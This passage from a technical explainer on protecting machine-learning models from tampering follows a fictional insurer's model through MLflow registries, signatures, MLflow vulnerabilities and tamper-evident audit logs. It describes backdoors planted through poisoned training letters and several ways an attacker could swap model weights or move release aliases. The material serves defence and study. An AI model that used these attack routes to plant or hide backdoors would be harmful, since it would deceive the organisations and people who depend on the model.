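The compliance officer's argument also assumes that the base model was clean and that nobody broke into the training service. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a hypothetical attacker who controls a legitimate training cluster and produces a backdoored model with a valid chain of attestations. Their real example of a compromised build system involves LiteLLM, an ordinary software package rather than a model. In early 2026 attackers used a compromised dependency in the system that built LiteLLM's releases to publish a version that stole cloud credentials and keys.

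Somebody has to vouch for the inputs before attested data can be considered clean. Laminator accepts certificates from outside organisations that have examined a dataset, and the insurer could ask a second team to review any letters added since the last training run. The record makes such a review more useful because it proves that the letters the team examined are the ones used to train version 7.

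The provenance record also helps after the fraud is discovered. The insurer can compare the letters used in March with a backup from January and find the additions. It can then search its records for every model trained on the March letters and retrain those models from the same base without the poisoned letters. If it had kept only a signature on version 7, it would know only that the backdoored weights were the ones it approved.

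## Model registries: how MLflow manages versions and releases

After fine-tuning, the insurer's training service adds version 7 to the company's model registry in MLflow, an open-source platform for recording training experiments and managing the models they produce. The insurer can set permissions for adding and releasing versions, but these don't protect the model if someone bypasses them.

### From a training run to an alias

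MLflow's records begin with a run, a single execution of training or evaluation code. According to MathWorks' manual *MLflow MATLAB Fluent API*, a run holds parameters (the settings for training), metrics such as accuracy, tags, and information about the datasets it used.

A training run produces a logged model, an object introduced in MLflow 3 to keep a model's record together throughout its life. It links to the model's code, parameters and metrics, according to *Track and compare models using MLflow Logged Models* by Databricks, which created MLflow and sells a managed version of it. Evaluation runs take an existing logged model as input, so if the data scientist tests her model on April's letters and again on May's, both results appear under the same model.

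To prepare the model for release, she registers it under the name "claims-reader", which makes it a version of the registered model with that name. According to the MLflow documentation, the first model registered under a name becomes version 1, and each later one gets the next number. People can attach tags, such as "validation_status: approved", to a registered model or to a single version. An alias is a movable name for one version. While "champion" points to version 6, a program that requests claims-reader@champion receives version 6. Once somebody moves the alias to version 7, the same request returns version 7.

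A model version is mostly a pointer to some files. The function that creates one requires only a name and the files' location, as JuliaAI's *Model version operations* shows for a Julia client. The link to a run is optional, so the registry can hold a version with no record of how it was made.

| Object | What MLflow normally records | What the team has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Times, a username, and the Git commit if the code runs as a script from a Git repository | Parameters, metrics and datasets, unless automatic logging covers them |
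| Logged model | Time, MLflow version, link to the run, lists of the software packages it needs | Digests of the files, notes on the data and limits |
| Registered model | Name, versions, aliases | Description, owner |
| Version | Number, location of the files | AIBOM, test results, approval |

The username comes from the computer that runs the training code, so it helps colleagues find each other but does not prove anyone's identity. MLflow can also store a digest for a dataset, and the example in Databricks' description of the logged-model interface is an MD5 hash. MD5 is good enough for detecting accidental changes to a dataset, but attackers can construct two different files with the same MD5 digest.

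A security reviewer could easily misread two items in these records. In MLflow, a "model signature" describes the inputs a model expects and the outputs it returns, including their names and data types, and has nothing to do with cryptography. MLflow prints the warning "Model logged without a signature" when it is missing, and Databricks requires one for every model in its Unity Catalog registry, so a reviewer might conclude that Databricks accepts only cryptographically signed models. The model's identifier, a string of 32 letters and digits, looks like a digest, but MLflow generates it at random, and it stays the same if somebody changes the weights.

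Older releases of MLflow put each model version in one of a few fixed stages, such as Staging, Production or Archived. The MLflow documentation for release 2.7.1 describes both stages and aliases. According to ZenML, a tool for building machine-learning pipelines, aliases had replaced stages by version 3, although commands that use stages still work. MLflow's current download function also accepts an address ending in "/Production". If the insurer restricts who can move aliases, it should check that none of its older programs still choose a model by stage.

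### Releasing version 7

The insurer's release process has six steps:

1. The training service logs the run, including the revision of the base model and the digest of the claims letters, and registers the result. MLflow numbers it version 7.
2. The service computes a digest of each file and writes the manifest and the AIBOM. It stores both outside MLflow and tags version 7 with their locations and with "validation_status: pending".
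3. An automated job scans the files, loads the model on an isolated machine and compares its accuracy with version 6's, on letters that neither model saw in training.
4. A reviewer from another team reads the results and the AIBOM. If she approves, the release service checks the files against the manifest and signs the manifest as releases@insurer.example.
5. The release service moves the alias.
6. The serving system finds version 7 through the alias, verifies the signature and loads the model.

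The fifth step takes two lines of code:

```python
client.set_registered_model_alias("claims-reader", "previous", 6)
client.set_registered_model_alias("claims-reader", "champion", 7)
```

The first line gives version 6 an alias, in case the insurer has to go back to it. The alias won't help if somebody deletes the old files to save space, so the insurer also has to keep version 6's files, signature and list of software packages.

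Open-source MLflow does not make the alias in step 5 depend on the approval in step 4. "validation_status" is ordinary text, and anyone with permission to update the model can change it to "approved" or move the alias while the status is still "pending". MLflow's *AI Model Registry Management Checklist for MLOps Engineers* recommends a stricter registry that blocks promotion of a version until every required approval is present. The checklist's approval record includes the approver's name, role, decision and reasons, and a link to the evidence. The insurer would have to build this approval check into its release service and allow only that service to move the alias.

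The checklist's permissions table weakens its approval gate by giving the heads of machine-learning teams both the authority to approve models and write access to production. An attacker who stole one team head's password could approve a model and release it. The insurer would do better to give write access only to the release service, and to have that service reject any approval by the person who trained the model.

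Each registry entry in the checklist has 12 required fields, including the owner, a fingerprint of the dataset and the Git commit of the training code. According to the checklist, when teams start with more than 50 fields, engineers find ways round the registry within weeks. This seems plausible, and it matters for security because the insurer cannot apply a gate to a model that someone deploys without registering it.

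The checklist also recommends a canary release, in which the new version handles 5 to 10 per cent of requests for 30 to 60 minutes before it takes over the rest. This works well for finding a model that crashes or responds slowly, but poorly for finding a backdoor, because an hour's worth of letters is unlikely to contain the attacker's phrase. The accuracy test in step 3 has the same weakness.

### Whether MLflow checks the files it loads

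Open-source MLflow does not seem to check a model's files against an approved digest when it loads them. In the source code, its download function finds files by run, name, version, alias or storage address, and has no argument for an expected digest. The MLmodel file that describes each saved model has no standard field for a digest either. Storage software may still detect a damaged transfer, but without a stored digest it cannot identify the files the insurer approved. If somebody replaces the weights in storage, a program that requests version 7 will receive the new weights.

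Such a check would not be technically difficult. GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for software developers, has checked files passed between jobs since March 2025. It computes a SHA-256 digest when a job uploads a file, computes it again on download and compares the two (GitHub, 2025). MLflow's developers also protect their own software better than MLflow protects the models stored in it. For MLflow 3.18.0, PyPI, the main public site for Python packages, provides a digest and a signed attestation of who published the files (PyPI, 2026).

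The insurer can add its own digests to the MLmodel file as custom metadata or to MLflow's database as tags. The MLmodel file sits in the same folder as the weights, so anyone who can replace the weights can probably replace the digest too. A tag is safer against someone who has access only to the file storage, but it doesn't help against someone who can also edit tags.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, ran into this problem when it added SHA-512 checksums to the models it publishes. Its Phabricator request, *Add sha512 checksum files to all the ML's models*, describes how another user of the shared machines might copy their own models into the same directory and overwrite the originals. One participant suggested also keeping the checksums somewhere with permissions separate from those of the directory's underlying storage.

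Signing the manifest solves most of this, because an attacker who changes the digests cannot produce a new signature. But modelstamp, a small Python package described on PyPI, signs and verifies with the same secret key, so every server that can check a model can also sign a forged one. With the public-key signatures that the insurer uses, the serving system needs no secret to check a model, so breaking into it doesn't let an attacker sign anything. Some third-party plug-ins for MLflow instead block predictions if the model's files no longer match an earlier record.

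MLflow's download function has a quirk that affects how the insurer should do the check. If the files are already on a disk that the program can reach and the program names no destination, the function returns their existing location instead of making a copy, which leaves the files open to change between verification and loading. The serving system should therefore ask for a private copy, verify the copy and load it:

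```python
path = download_artifacts("models:/claims-reader@champion", dst_path=private_folder)
verify_signature(path)
model = load_model(path)
```

Here "verify_signature" stands for the insurer's own check. The training service needs to run the same check before it uses version 7 as the starting point for version 8. Otherwise, a backdoor in an altered version 7 could carry over to version 8, which would then receive a valid signature. Google lists this among the times when users should verify a model, along with when they upload it to a hub and when they select it for deployment.

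Advice to practitioners has given signatures less attention than access control. Calefato, Lanubile and Quaranta (2024), in *Security Risks and Best Practices of MLOps*, searched for guidance on securing machine-learning operations and found 13 sources that met their criteria, 12 of which were web articles rather than academic papers. Seven of the 13 warned of model tampering or theft. Six recommended access controls and records of user activity, but only one recommended encrypting and signing models. Thirteen sources are weak evidence about a whole industry, and Calefato and colleagues take the small number as a sign that the subject was young.

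Two years later, the tools had not caught up, according to Chainguard's *The maturity gap in ML pipeline infrastructure* (2026). Chainguard argues that tools such as MLflow should build in verification so that individual teams don't have to add it. The company sells secured software packages, so it benefits when readers worry about ordinary ones, but MLflow's source code supports it on this point.

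### What managed registries add

In a managed registry, another company runs the service and the storage behind it. When a user registers a model in Databricks' older Workspace Model Registry, Databricks copies the files to a secure location that the registry manages, so later changes to the training run's original files don't affect the registered version. In open-source MLflow, a version may still point to the folder where the training run saved the files, and the data scientist may still be able to write to that folder.

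Databricks' newer registry is part of Unity Catalog, its system for managing access to data and models. Model names have three parts, such as prod.ml_team.claims_reader, and the first part names a catalog with its own access rules. Databricks' *Manage model lifecycle in Unity Catalog* gives the example of a production catalog from which only administrators can delete. It also cautions that a version in the "prod" catalog does not necessarily serve production traffic. Databricks also offers deployment jobs, which can evaluate a model, release it in stages and log each version's status.

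Cloudera, another data-platform company, has a registry that stores MLflow models. To download a version's files, a program must present a token with permission for that model and version, according to Cloudera's *Downloading MLFlow models using API endpoint*. This mainly protects the model from theft, since it restricts reading the files but not writing them.

Managed registries reduce the number of people who can reach the files, and the insurer no longer has to keep the server up to date. The insurer still needs its own signature, because the provider's administrators, or anyone who steals an administrator's password, may still be able to change a model. The difference from open-source MLflow has narrowed. MLflow's overview of its registry mentions role-based access only for managed services, but MLflow's *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)* now describes roles for self-hosted servers, which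 work only after somebody switches authentication on.

### Replacing a model from inside

An attacker who has broken into the insurer's network can replace the model in at least two ways. She can move the champion alias to her own version, or overwrite version 7's files in storage without changing the alias.

Moving the alias takes one command and leaves all the files intact. Someone who looks at the registry will see that champion points to version 8, but may assume a colleague released it. The serving system's signature check stops this attack if version 8 has no valid signature. But the attacker could instead point champion at version 3, which would pass the check because the insurer approved and signed it two years ago, before withdrawing it because of a fault. To prevent that, the serving system must either check a list of the releases it may currently run or reject signatures on withdrawn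 ones.

Overwriting the files is harder to notice in MLflow, because the registry still shows the same version, tags and alias. If the weights are in a cloud storage bucket, anyone whose cloud account can write to that bucket can replace them, even without an MLflow account. Companies often give this access to the training service, a few engineers and the MLflow server.

MLflow's permission levels separate these roles only roughly. MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password* lists four levels of access (READ, USE, EDIT and MANAGE) and a setting for no access. By default, every user can read everything. EDIT lets a user update a registered model, which includes adding a version and moving an alias, so a data scientist who can register version 8 of claims-reader can probably also release it. The insurer can prevent this by keeping a second registered model, claims-reader-production,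 on which only the release service has EDIT. This resembles the separate production catalog in Databricks.

### Flaws in MLflow itself

Permissions work only if the software enforces them correctly, and researchers found many flaws in MLflow during 2026. The table lists most of the flaws described here, with their numbers in the CVE list, the public register of software vulnerabilities. "Before 3.15.0" means that 3.15.0 contains the fix.

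| Class | Flaw | Affected versions |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | CVE-2026-2635: known default password for the administrator | Before 3.16.1 |
| Authentication | CVE-2026-2652: job and tracing functions open to anyone | Before 3.10.0 |
| Server requests | CVE-2026-2393: logged-in user can send the server to internal addresses | Before 3.9.0 |
| Server requests | CVE-2026-64849: the same without a login, and the attacker can read the reply | Before 3.15.0 |
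| File access | CVE-2026-2614: anyone can read files on the server | 3.9.0 and earlier |
| File access | CVE-2026-33866: user can download models without permission | Up to 3.10.1 |
| File access | CVE-2026-69148: user can read another user's files through a new version | Before 3.15.0 |
| File access | CVE-2026-2651: user can overwrite another user's model files | Before 3.10.0 or 3.11.0-rc.1 (accounts differ) |
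| Code execution | CVE-2026-0545: anyone can submit jobs, which may run commands | No fix listed in April 2026 |

**Authentication.** MLflow doesn't require a login unless an administrator turns on authentication. The server then creates an account called "admin" with the password "password1234", which the MLflow documentation publishes along with advice to change it immediately. Zero Day Initiative's *MLflow Use of Default Password Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2026) reports that an attacker who finds a server with the original password can log in as the administrator and run code. The researchers reported this in October 2025, and their advisory now lists 3.16.1 as the fixed version. Some distributors had already addressed the problem themselves. For example, HPE's *Defining RBACs on MLflow Experiments* says that its platform disables the default account.

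Part of an MLflow server could still have been open after an administrator changed the password. MLflow uses two web frameworks, Flask and FastAPI, and its login check did not cover several of the FastAPI functions. According to GitLab's advisory database, anyone on the network could submit jobs, read their results, cancel them, or add false tracing data to experiments.

**Requests from the server.** MLflow can send a message, called a webhook, to a web address when something happens in the registry. The more serious of the two flaws let anyone ask the server to test a webhook without logging in. OSV's *CVE-2026-64849* explains that MLflow checked the address it received but then followed redirects to other addresses without checking them. An attacker could use this to reach the cloud provider's metadata service, which commonly gives programs on a cloud machine their temporary credentials.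 OffSeq's *CVE-2026-2393* lists the theft of cloud credentials as a possible consequence of the earlier flaw too. If the stolen credentials allow writing to the model storage, the attacker can overwrite version 7 without going through MLflow again. On 19 August 2026, CISA added the later flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used in practice, as MITRE's official entry, *CVE-2026-64849*, shows.

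Most of MLflow's file-access flaws allow reading but not writing. Corgea's *MLflow allows an unauthenticated remote attacker to read arbitrary files* describes one in which an attacker could register a version with a tag that marks it as a prompt (a stored instruction for a language model) instead of a model. MLflow then skipped its check on the file location, so the version could point to any file on the server. A configuration file containing a storage password would be an obvious target. OSV's *CVE-2026-33866* (2026) describes another flaw, which let users download saved models from experiments they had no permission to see. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-69148* (2026) reports a third, which let a user create a version that pointed to a colleague's folder and then read the folder's contents. Corgea's *MLflow authenticated users can enumerate any registered model versions* describes a less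 serious flaw that showed any logged-in user the complete list of versions.

The flaw that let users overwrite each other's model files matters most for tampering, because the insurer's data scientists could have used it to change an approved model in place. The description on GitLab gives 3.10.0 as the fixed version, but the list of versions beside it gives 3.11.0-rc.1, so it is safer to assume that the flaw was fixed in the later version.

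A related flaw affects lineage. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Mlflow package* describes how any logged-in user could add dataset records to another user's run, although MLflow correctly stopped the same user from adding a metric. This doesn't change the model's weights, but someone could falsely record that version 7 was trained on a particular dataset. If researchers later found that the dataset was poisoned, the insurer might withdraw a good model.

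**Code execution.** The job functions are dangerous on servers where an administrator has enabled jobs and allowed at least one kind. Anyone on the network could then submit a job of that kind, and use it to run commands or change files if the job is designed to do so. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0545* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, classifies this as missing authentication for a critical function. Snyk's *Missing Authentication for Critical Function Affecting mlflow package, versions [0,]* (2026), from a security company, lists no fixed version. The FastAPI flaw fixed in 3.10.0 concerns the same kind of function, so the same change may have fixed both, but the insurer would be wise to leave jobs off unless it needs them.

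Attackers can also run code through MLflow without exploiting a vulnerability. MLflow's standard example for scikit-learn, a common machine-learning library, saves the model as a pickle file, which can run code when it is loaded. Anyone allowed to register such a model can therefore run code on the machines that load it, starting with the machine that tests new versions. For this reason, the insurer runs its tests on an isolated machine that holds no passwords for the storage or the release service.

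The number of MLflow servers that strangers can reach is hard to determine. eSecurity Planet's *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* reports that Censys, which scans the internet for exposed servers, found one of 43 AI tools visible at more than 294,000 public internet addresses, up from about 183,000 in October 2025. That total combines all 43 tools, so it gives little indication of how many servers run MLflow. The security company CrowdSec, which has watched attacks on the FastAPI flaw, describes exploitation as limited and attributes this to the small number of exposed servers. It saw attackers target servers selectively for two weeks, before attacks jumped to the highest volume it had recorded for that flaw.

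### Protecting the registry

The insurer should first update MLflow to version 3.16.1 or later, which contains the fixes for every flaw in the table except possibly CVE-2026-0545. The MLflow site has since announced 3.18.0. MLflow keeps its user accounts in a database, so a server set up years ago may still have its original administrator password after an update. The insurer should change the administrator password in any case.

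Authentication should not depend on MLflow alone, because MLflow's own authentication has often left parts of the server open. If the insurer puts the server on an internal network, behind a gateway that requires the company login, an attacker must get past the gateway before exploiting a flaw like the one in the FastAPI functions. This setup would have helped much less against the flaws that require an ordinary account, because every data scientist has one.

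Separation of duties limits what those users can do alone. People who train models can add versions to claims-reader, but only the release service can write to claims-reader-production, and it requires approval from someone other than the person who added the version. A dishonest data scientist would then need a colleague's help or password to get her version released, although a flaw that let her overwrite files would still bypass these controls.

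The storage needs its own permissions for that reason. After the release service copies version 7 to a production bucket, the serving system should be able to read the files there, but no person or system, including the MLflow server, should be able to replace them. The checklist recommends write-once storage, enforced by the infrastructure rather than by convention. On some cloud services, "write-once" protects the old copy but still lets someone upload a newer one under the same name, and programs fetch the newest by default. The insurer has to test that its own setting prevents this.

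The insurer can limit the damage from stolen cloud credentials by giving the MLflow server no write access to the production bucket and blocking its requests to the metadata service where it doesn't need them. The last defence is the signature check in the serving system. It works even if an attacker controls both MLflow and the storage, because the serving system checks the files it gets from them against the signer's identity and the list of permitted releases in its own configuration.

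### "Version 7 is approved, so the approved model is running"

An auditor asks which model reads the insurer's claims letters. The head of data science opens MLflow and finds that champion points to version 7, with the tag "validation_status: approved". She replies that the approved model is running. The MLflow page would look the same in all of these situations:

| What happened | What is running | Where the insurer could find out |
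|---|---|---|
| The data scientist set the tag and moved the alias herself | A model that nobody else reviewed | The missing signature of the release service |
| Someone overwrote the weights after approval | An altered version 7 | The signature check at the next load |
| The serving system has not reloaded since the alias moved | Version 6 | The serving system's record of what it loaded |
| During an outage, an engineer told the serving system to load from a shared drive | Whatever is on the drive | The serving system's configuration |

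The third case is probably the most common and is usually harmless. A program that loads a model keeps it in memory, so moving the alias has no effect until the program loads the model again. This delay becomes a security problem when the insurer moves the alias to replace a bad model, because MLflow will show the replacement at once while the program continues to use the bad model to recommend payments.

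The head of data science could answer the auditor properly if the serving system reported the digests of the files it had loaded and she compared them with the manifest signed by the release service. She would need the version number only to find the right manifest. An attacker who controlled the serving system could report the correct digests while running something else, so the insurer might have a separate, better-protected machine collect the report, or restart the serving system from a clean image before an important audit.

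## Audit logs: who did what to a model, and when

The MLflow page that the head of data science opened for the auditor shows where the champion alias points today, but not where it pointed last Tuesday or who has moved it since. To learn that, the insurer needs an audit log, which records in time order who did what to which artifact and can later serve as evidence.

Engineers also use the word "log" for other records. An experiment log holds the settings and results of a training run, such as the error after every thousand steps, and data scientists use it to build a better model. Monitoring data describe the health of a running system, such as its response times and error rates. Suppose the share of letters that the insurer's model recommends for payment jumps from 61 to 74 per cent one night. The monitoring data show when the jump happened, and the experiment log shows that version 7 never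 behaved like this in testing. Neither normally shows who caused the change, but an audit log might show that somebody used the training service's account to overwrite the weights three minutes before the jump.

The insurer also has to treat its audit log more strictly than its monitoring data. Losing a random tenth of the monitoring data would leave the averages much the same, but even one missing audit entry may be one that an attacker removed.

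### What to record

Seven kinds of event cover most of a model's life at the insurer:

| Event | Details worth recording | What somebody may ask later |
|---|---|---|
| Download from a hub | Repository, revision, digest of the files received | Did we ever fetch the bad release? |
| Registration | Model name, version, training run | Who brought this model in? |
| Alias change | Alias, old version, new version | Which version was champion on 3 March? |
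| Permission change | Whose access, to what, before and after | Who could have written to the files? |
| File write | Path, old and new digest | When did the weights change? |
| Deployment | Version, servers, approver | Who decided to put it into service? |
| Load | Machine, digest of the files it loaded | What was really running? |

Deployment is a decision someone makes, after which a machine may load the model many times. The insurer should also record any change to the logging itself and any refused attempts, which may be the only evidence that someone was probing the access controls.

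An entry for the release of version 7 might look like this, with invented values:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-03-24T09:20:14Z",
  "actor": "release-service",
  "approved_by": "reviewer-0412",
  "action": "alias.set",
  "artifact": {
    "name": "claims-reader-production",
    "version": "7",
    "digest": "sha256:5be0..."
  },
  "change": { "alias": "champion", "from": "6", "to": "7" },
  "origin": "10.20.4.17",
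  "result": "success"
}
```

The time is in UTC, and every machine needs an accurate clock. If the storage server's clock runs four minutes fast, a file write can appear to come after the load that used the new file. The actor is a service, so the entry also identifies the person who approved the release. If five engineers share one account, the "actor" field narrows the search to five people at best. The origin is the network address of the machine that sent the request.

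Each entry identifies the whole model by a single root digest. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests computing this digest from the list of file digests, so that different supply-chain documents can refer to a model by the same value. The software that writes the entry should calculate the digest from the model files. If the serving system copies it from the registry instead, the entry records what the insurer expected to load, which is not much use when someone has swapped the files.

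MLflow's checklist recommends six searchable fields for an audit log: the model, version, event type, actor, time and outcome. It omits the digest, so an entry with only those fields would show that the serving system successfully loaded version 7 whether or not an attacker had overwritten the weights.

### What the platforms log by default

Hugging Face provides audit logs only to organisations on its Team plan, which costs $20 per user a month, or a higher plan (*Team & Enterprise plans*). According to Hugging Face's *Audit Logs*, administrators can see who created, moved or deleted a repository, changed its settings, joined the organisation or received a new role, and can download the log as a file. But the listed events do not include commits, which add new weights to a repository, or model downloads. Boudier, in *Hugging Face Enterprise*, a sales guide from August 2026, promises administrators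 "all changes made to their organization", which is accurate only if changes to the contents of its models are excluded.

A repository's Git history records commits, but the publisher can rewrite it. Hugging Face's *Storage limits* suggests squashing the history, which merges many commits into one, when a repository has too many. In a thread on the company's forum, *Will LFS related functionality come to hf_api?*, a reply describes squashing as a method for power users and mentions deleting and recreating the repository, which loses all its history. Both methods have legitimate uses, but either can remove the record of who changed the weights. The audit log has events for deleting and creating a repository but none for squashing. The storage buckets that Hugging Face introduced in March 2026 keep no earlier versions, so they would be a poor place to store approved models or an audit log.

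Records of downloads cost more. A publisher on the Enterprise Plus plan can buy a log of individual download requests. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* replaces each user's identity in this log with an irreversible hash. The publisher could use the log to estimate how many accounts downloaded a bad release, but not to warn them. For companies that download models, Boudier describes Model Gateway, a proxy inside the company's network that can attribute each download to an employee. In August, it was still a preview for selected Enterprise Plus customers.

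Hugging Face's documentation gives no retention period for the audit log. RunReveal, a company that collects logs for its customers, states in *Hugging Face Audit Logs* that an export is limited to the latest 100,000 events. That covers 200 days for an organisation with 500 events a day, but only 20 days for one with 5,000.

Amazon's cloud platform, AWS, turns on logging by default and lets customers view the logs for free. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history* describes an immutable record of the past 90 days of management events, such as creating a storage bucket or changing who may use it. Reading, writing or deleting a file in a bucket is a data event, which AWS doesn't log by default. If the insurer keeps version 7 in an AWS bucket and never changes these settings, it can find out who gave a contractor write access, but not that the contractor then replaced the weights.

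The insurer can create a trail, which is a continuing record in its own storage, and add data events for the buckets it cares about. Those events still don't appear on the event history page, so an investigator who searches only there may conclude that nothing happened. The page also covers only one account and one region at a time.

If the insurer hosts its own MLflow server, it will probably have to build most of the audit log itself. MLflow's announcement of version 3.13.0, which added roles and an administration page, mentions no audit log. The registry keeps only the current target of each alias and the current value of each tag. If authentication is off, the server also has no reliable user name to record. The web server's request log may help a little, but such logs normally include a request's address and path and omit its body, where MLflow's client puts the alias and version number.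 If the insurer's gateway stores the user's company login and the body of every request that changes something, the insurer has a usable log of the registry and can choose how long to keep it.

The MLflow checklist proposes a managed PostgreSQL database and versioned file storage for an append-only log. This is a reasonable start, but the claim that it provides "append-only audit semantics" is too strong. A database administrator can edit or delete rows in an ordinary PostgreSQL table, and anyone with enough permission can delete old versions of a file.

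Managed registries record more. Databricks' Unity Catalog logs the creation of a model version and the setting of an alias, two of the events the insurer most wants. On Azure, these logs require the Premium plan, according to Microsoft's *Diagnostic log reference*, and Azure Databricks retains a copy for up to a year for security and fraud analysis. According to Microsoft, its own model registry, in Azure Machine Learning, logs write operations with the user's identity and the asset's name and version.

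### Chaining the entries together

An intruder who controls the MLflow server can edit any log stored on it. The simplest protection is for each system to send its entries immediately to a separate machine with different administrators. The intruder can then stop new entries but can't erase those already sent. The log machine's administrators could still change entries, and cryptography lets other people detect such changes but doesn't prevent them.

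Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, proposed linking each time-stamp to the one before, so that even the time-stamping service could not secretly backdate a document. An audit log can use the same idea, called a hash chain. The log machine hashes each entry together with the previous digest:

d₁ = H(start, entry 1)

d₂ = H(d₁, entry 2)

d₃ = H(d₂, entry 3)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256 and "start" is a fixed value. Suppose an administrator wants to hide that a contractor had access to the production bucket, and changes "contractor" to "release service" in entry 2. The digests below are invented:

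| Entry | Original event | Original digest | Digest after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training service registers version 7 | 3c91... | 3c91... |
| 2 | Administrator gives contractor write access | e07a... | 19bf... |
| 3 | Serving system loads version 7 | 58d4... | 77c2... |

If he changes only the text, entry 2 no longer produces e07a. If he replaces e07a with 19bf, entry 3 no longer produces 58d4. He can recalculate that value too, which makes the chain consistent again, but the chain then ends in 77c2 instead of 58d4. Anyone who kept a copy of 58d4 can detect the change.

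A copy of the last digest is therefore enough to check every entry up to that point, provided someone outside the administrator's reach holds it. The insurer could email the digest to its external auditor every evening. An administrator could then still rewrite today's entries undetected before the email goes out, but not yesterday's. If the administrator deletes entry 3, the last in the log, the remaining chain is valid and ends in e07a, and only the auditor's copy of 58d4 shows that an entry is missing.

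*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to protect log entries on a machine that an attacker may later take over. The machine uses a secret key to authenticate each entry, derives the next key by hashing the current one, and erases the old key. An intruder finds only the current key, which lets her forge entries from then on. She can't recover the earlier keys, so she can't convincingly rewrite the entries that record how she got in.

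### Merkle trees and inclusion proofs

Checking one entry in a long hash chain takes a lot of data because the checker has to follow the chain from that entry to the end. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimated that a classic chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that a randomly chosen entry is in a log of 80 million. Their prototype needed three kilobytes because it arranged the digests in a tree, a structure Merkle described in *A Digital Signature Based on a Conventional Encryption Function* (1987).

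In a Merkle tree, the log machine hashes each entry, then hashes the digests in pairs, then the results in pairs, until one digest remains at the top, called the root. With four entries:

```
          root
         /    \
        x      y
       / \    / \
      a   b  c   d
```

Here a to d are the digests of entries 1 to 4, x = H(a, b), y = H(c, d) and root = H(x, y). The log's operator signs the root and gives it to anyone who asks.

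Suppose the auditor has the signed root and a copy of entry 3, and wants to know whether the entry is in the log. The operator sends her an inclusion proof, d and x. She hashes entry 3 to get c, hashes c with d to get y, and hashes x with y. If the result equals the root, the entry is in the log at that position. To cheat, the operator would have to find two different inputs with the same digest, which is practically impossible with SHA-256.

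The proof needs two digests for a log of four entries, three for eight, and one more each time the log doubles. Twenty doublings of a single entry give 1,048,576, so a log of one million entries needs about 20 digests. A SHA-256 digest is 32 bytes, so that proof takes 640 bytes. A billion entries would need about 30 digests, or 960 bytes.

The specification *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) uses this structure, but prefixes each log entry with the byte 0 and each pair of digests with the byte 1 before hashing them. Without these prefixes, somebody could present the pair a and b as a log entry, because it would hash to x.

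An inclusion proof can't show that an entry is absent from the log. To be sure that nobody has signed a model in its name, the insurer has to monitor every entry, as with the public log behind Sigstore.

### Consistency proofs and witnesses

The auditor saved the root of the four-entry log on Monday. By Tuesday it has six entries and a new root. She wants to know that the operator has only added entries and has not altered the first four. The operator hashes entries 5 and 6, and hashes those two digests together to get z. The new root is then

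new root = H(old root, z)

For a consistency proof, the operator sends her z. She combines it with the root she saved and checks that the result matches the new root. If the operator had changed entry 2 overnight, the left half of the tree would have a different digest, and he could not find a z that produced a match. The proof is this short because four is a power of two. A consistency proof for a log of a million entries needs at most 21 digests.

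A dishonest operator can also keep two logs. He shows the insurer one in which the contractor received write access, and the auditor one in which this never happened. The insurer and the auditor each check new roots only against roots they have already seen, so both logs pass every consistency proof as long as he only appends to them. The two would discover the deception if they compared roots for the same number of entries, but they may never think to.

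Outside witnesses do the comparison routinely. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2016) propose a version of this in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*. Each of a log's witnesses stores the last root it signed, requests proof that the new root is consistent with it, and signs the new root only if the proof is correct. Users accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

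If a log's root needs signatures from three of five witnesses, two conflicting roots need six signatures, so both can be accepted if a single witness signs both. If each root needs four of five, the two roots need eight signatures, and at least three witnesses would have to cheat. However, requiring four means the log can't produce acceptable roots when two witnesses are offline.

The insurer could ask its audit firm and a few business partners to act as witnesses for its private log. They would receive only digests and proofs, not the entries, so they would learn little about the insurer's models or staff, but they also couldn't check whether any entry is true.

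### "The log shows no change, so nothing changed"

In September the auditor asks whether anyone has altered version 7 since its release in March. An engineer searches the registry's log, finds no entries for version 7 after the release, and answers that nothing has changed.

But on 11 April, an attacker used stolen credentials for the training service to overwrite model.safetensors directly in the production bucket, which the insurer had not yet made write-once. MLflow received no request, so the gateway recorded nothing. CloudTrail was on its default settings, so it didn't record the write either. Every entry the engineer read was true, the Merkle root matched, and all the witnesses had signed it, but the log had no entry for the overwrite.

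She assumed that the logs covered every route to the files. If the insurer had switched on data events for the bucket, it would have an entry for the write, with the time and the training service's account. That covers one route, but someone can also copy a file onto the serving machine's disk or restore an old backup over the new files, and the insurer is unlikely to think of every route in advance.

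Recording the digest at each load avoids much of this problem, because any earlier change to the files changes the digest, however the attacker got in. The load entry for 12 April would have contained a digest other than 5be0, even though no log recorded the write.

The serving system must also have written an accurate entry in the first place, because a hash chain preserves false entries as well as true ones. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends treating a signed statement about a model as a claim by a particular party, whom readers can stop believing if the claim proves false. A second, independent record also helps. For example, if the storage service logs which version of each file the serving system read, an attacker has to falsify both records.

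Part of the log may also be missing. On 15 September, CloudTrail's event history goes back only to about the middle of June, so even the management events from April are gone unless the insurer kept its own copy. On Hugging Face, an attacker might be able to push older events out of reach of an export by creating and cancelling thousands of jobs, since each action produces an entry. A night with no entries can mean that nothing happened or that the logging program had crashed. Numbering the entries makes it possible to detect a deletion in the middle of the log, and adding an automatic entry every few minutes makes it possible to detect an interruption.

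Finally, somebody has to compare the log with the artifact. The load entry of 12 April, with its wrong digest, could have sat in the insurer's tamper-evident log for five months without anyone looking at it. A program could compare each load with the signed manifest as it happens. The engineer could then give the auditor a narrower but better answer, that according to the production servers' own entries, every load recorded between March and September matched the approved digest.

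### How long to keep the log, and what to leave out

The MLflow checklist recommends keeping records for three years for low-risk models, five for medium-risk models and seven for high-risk or regulated ones, far longer than the 90 days of CloudTrail's event history. The law may also set a minimum. For security, a model's log should probably be kept at least as long as any model derived from it, because a backdoor may go unnoticed for that long.

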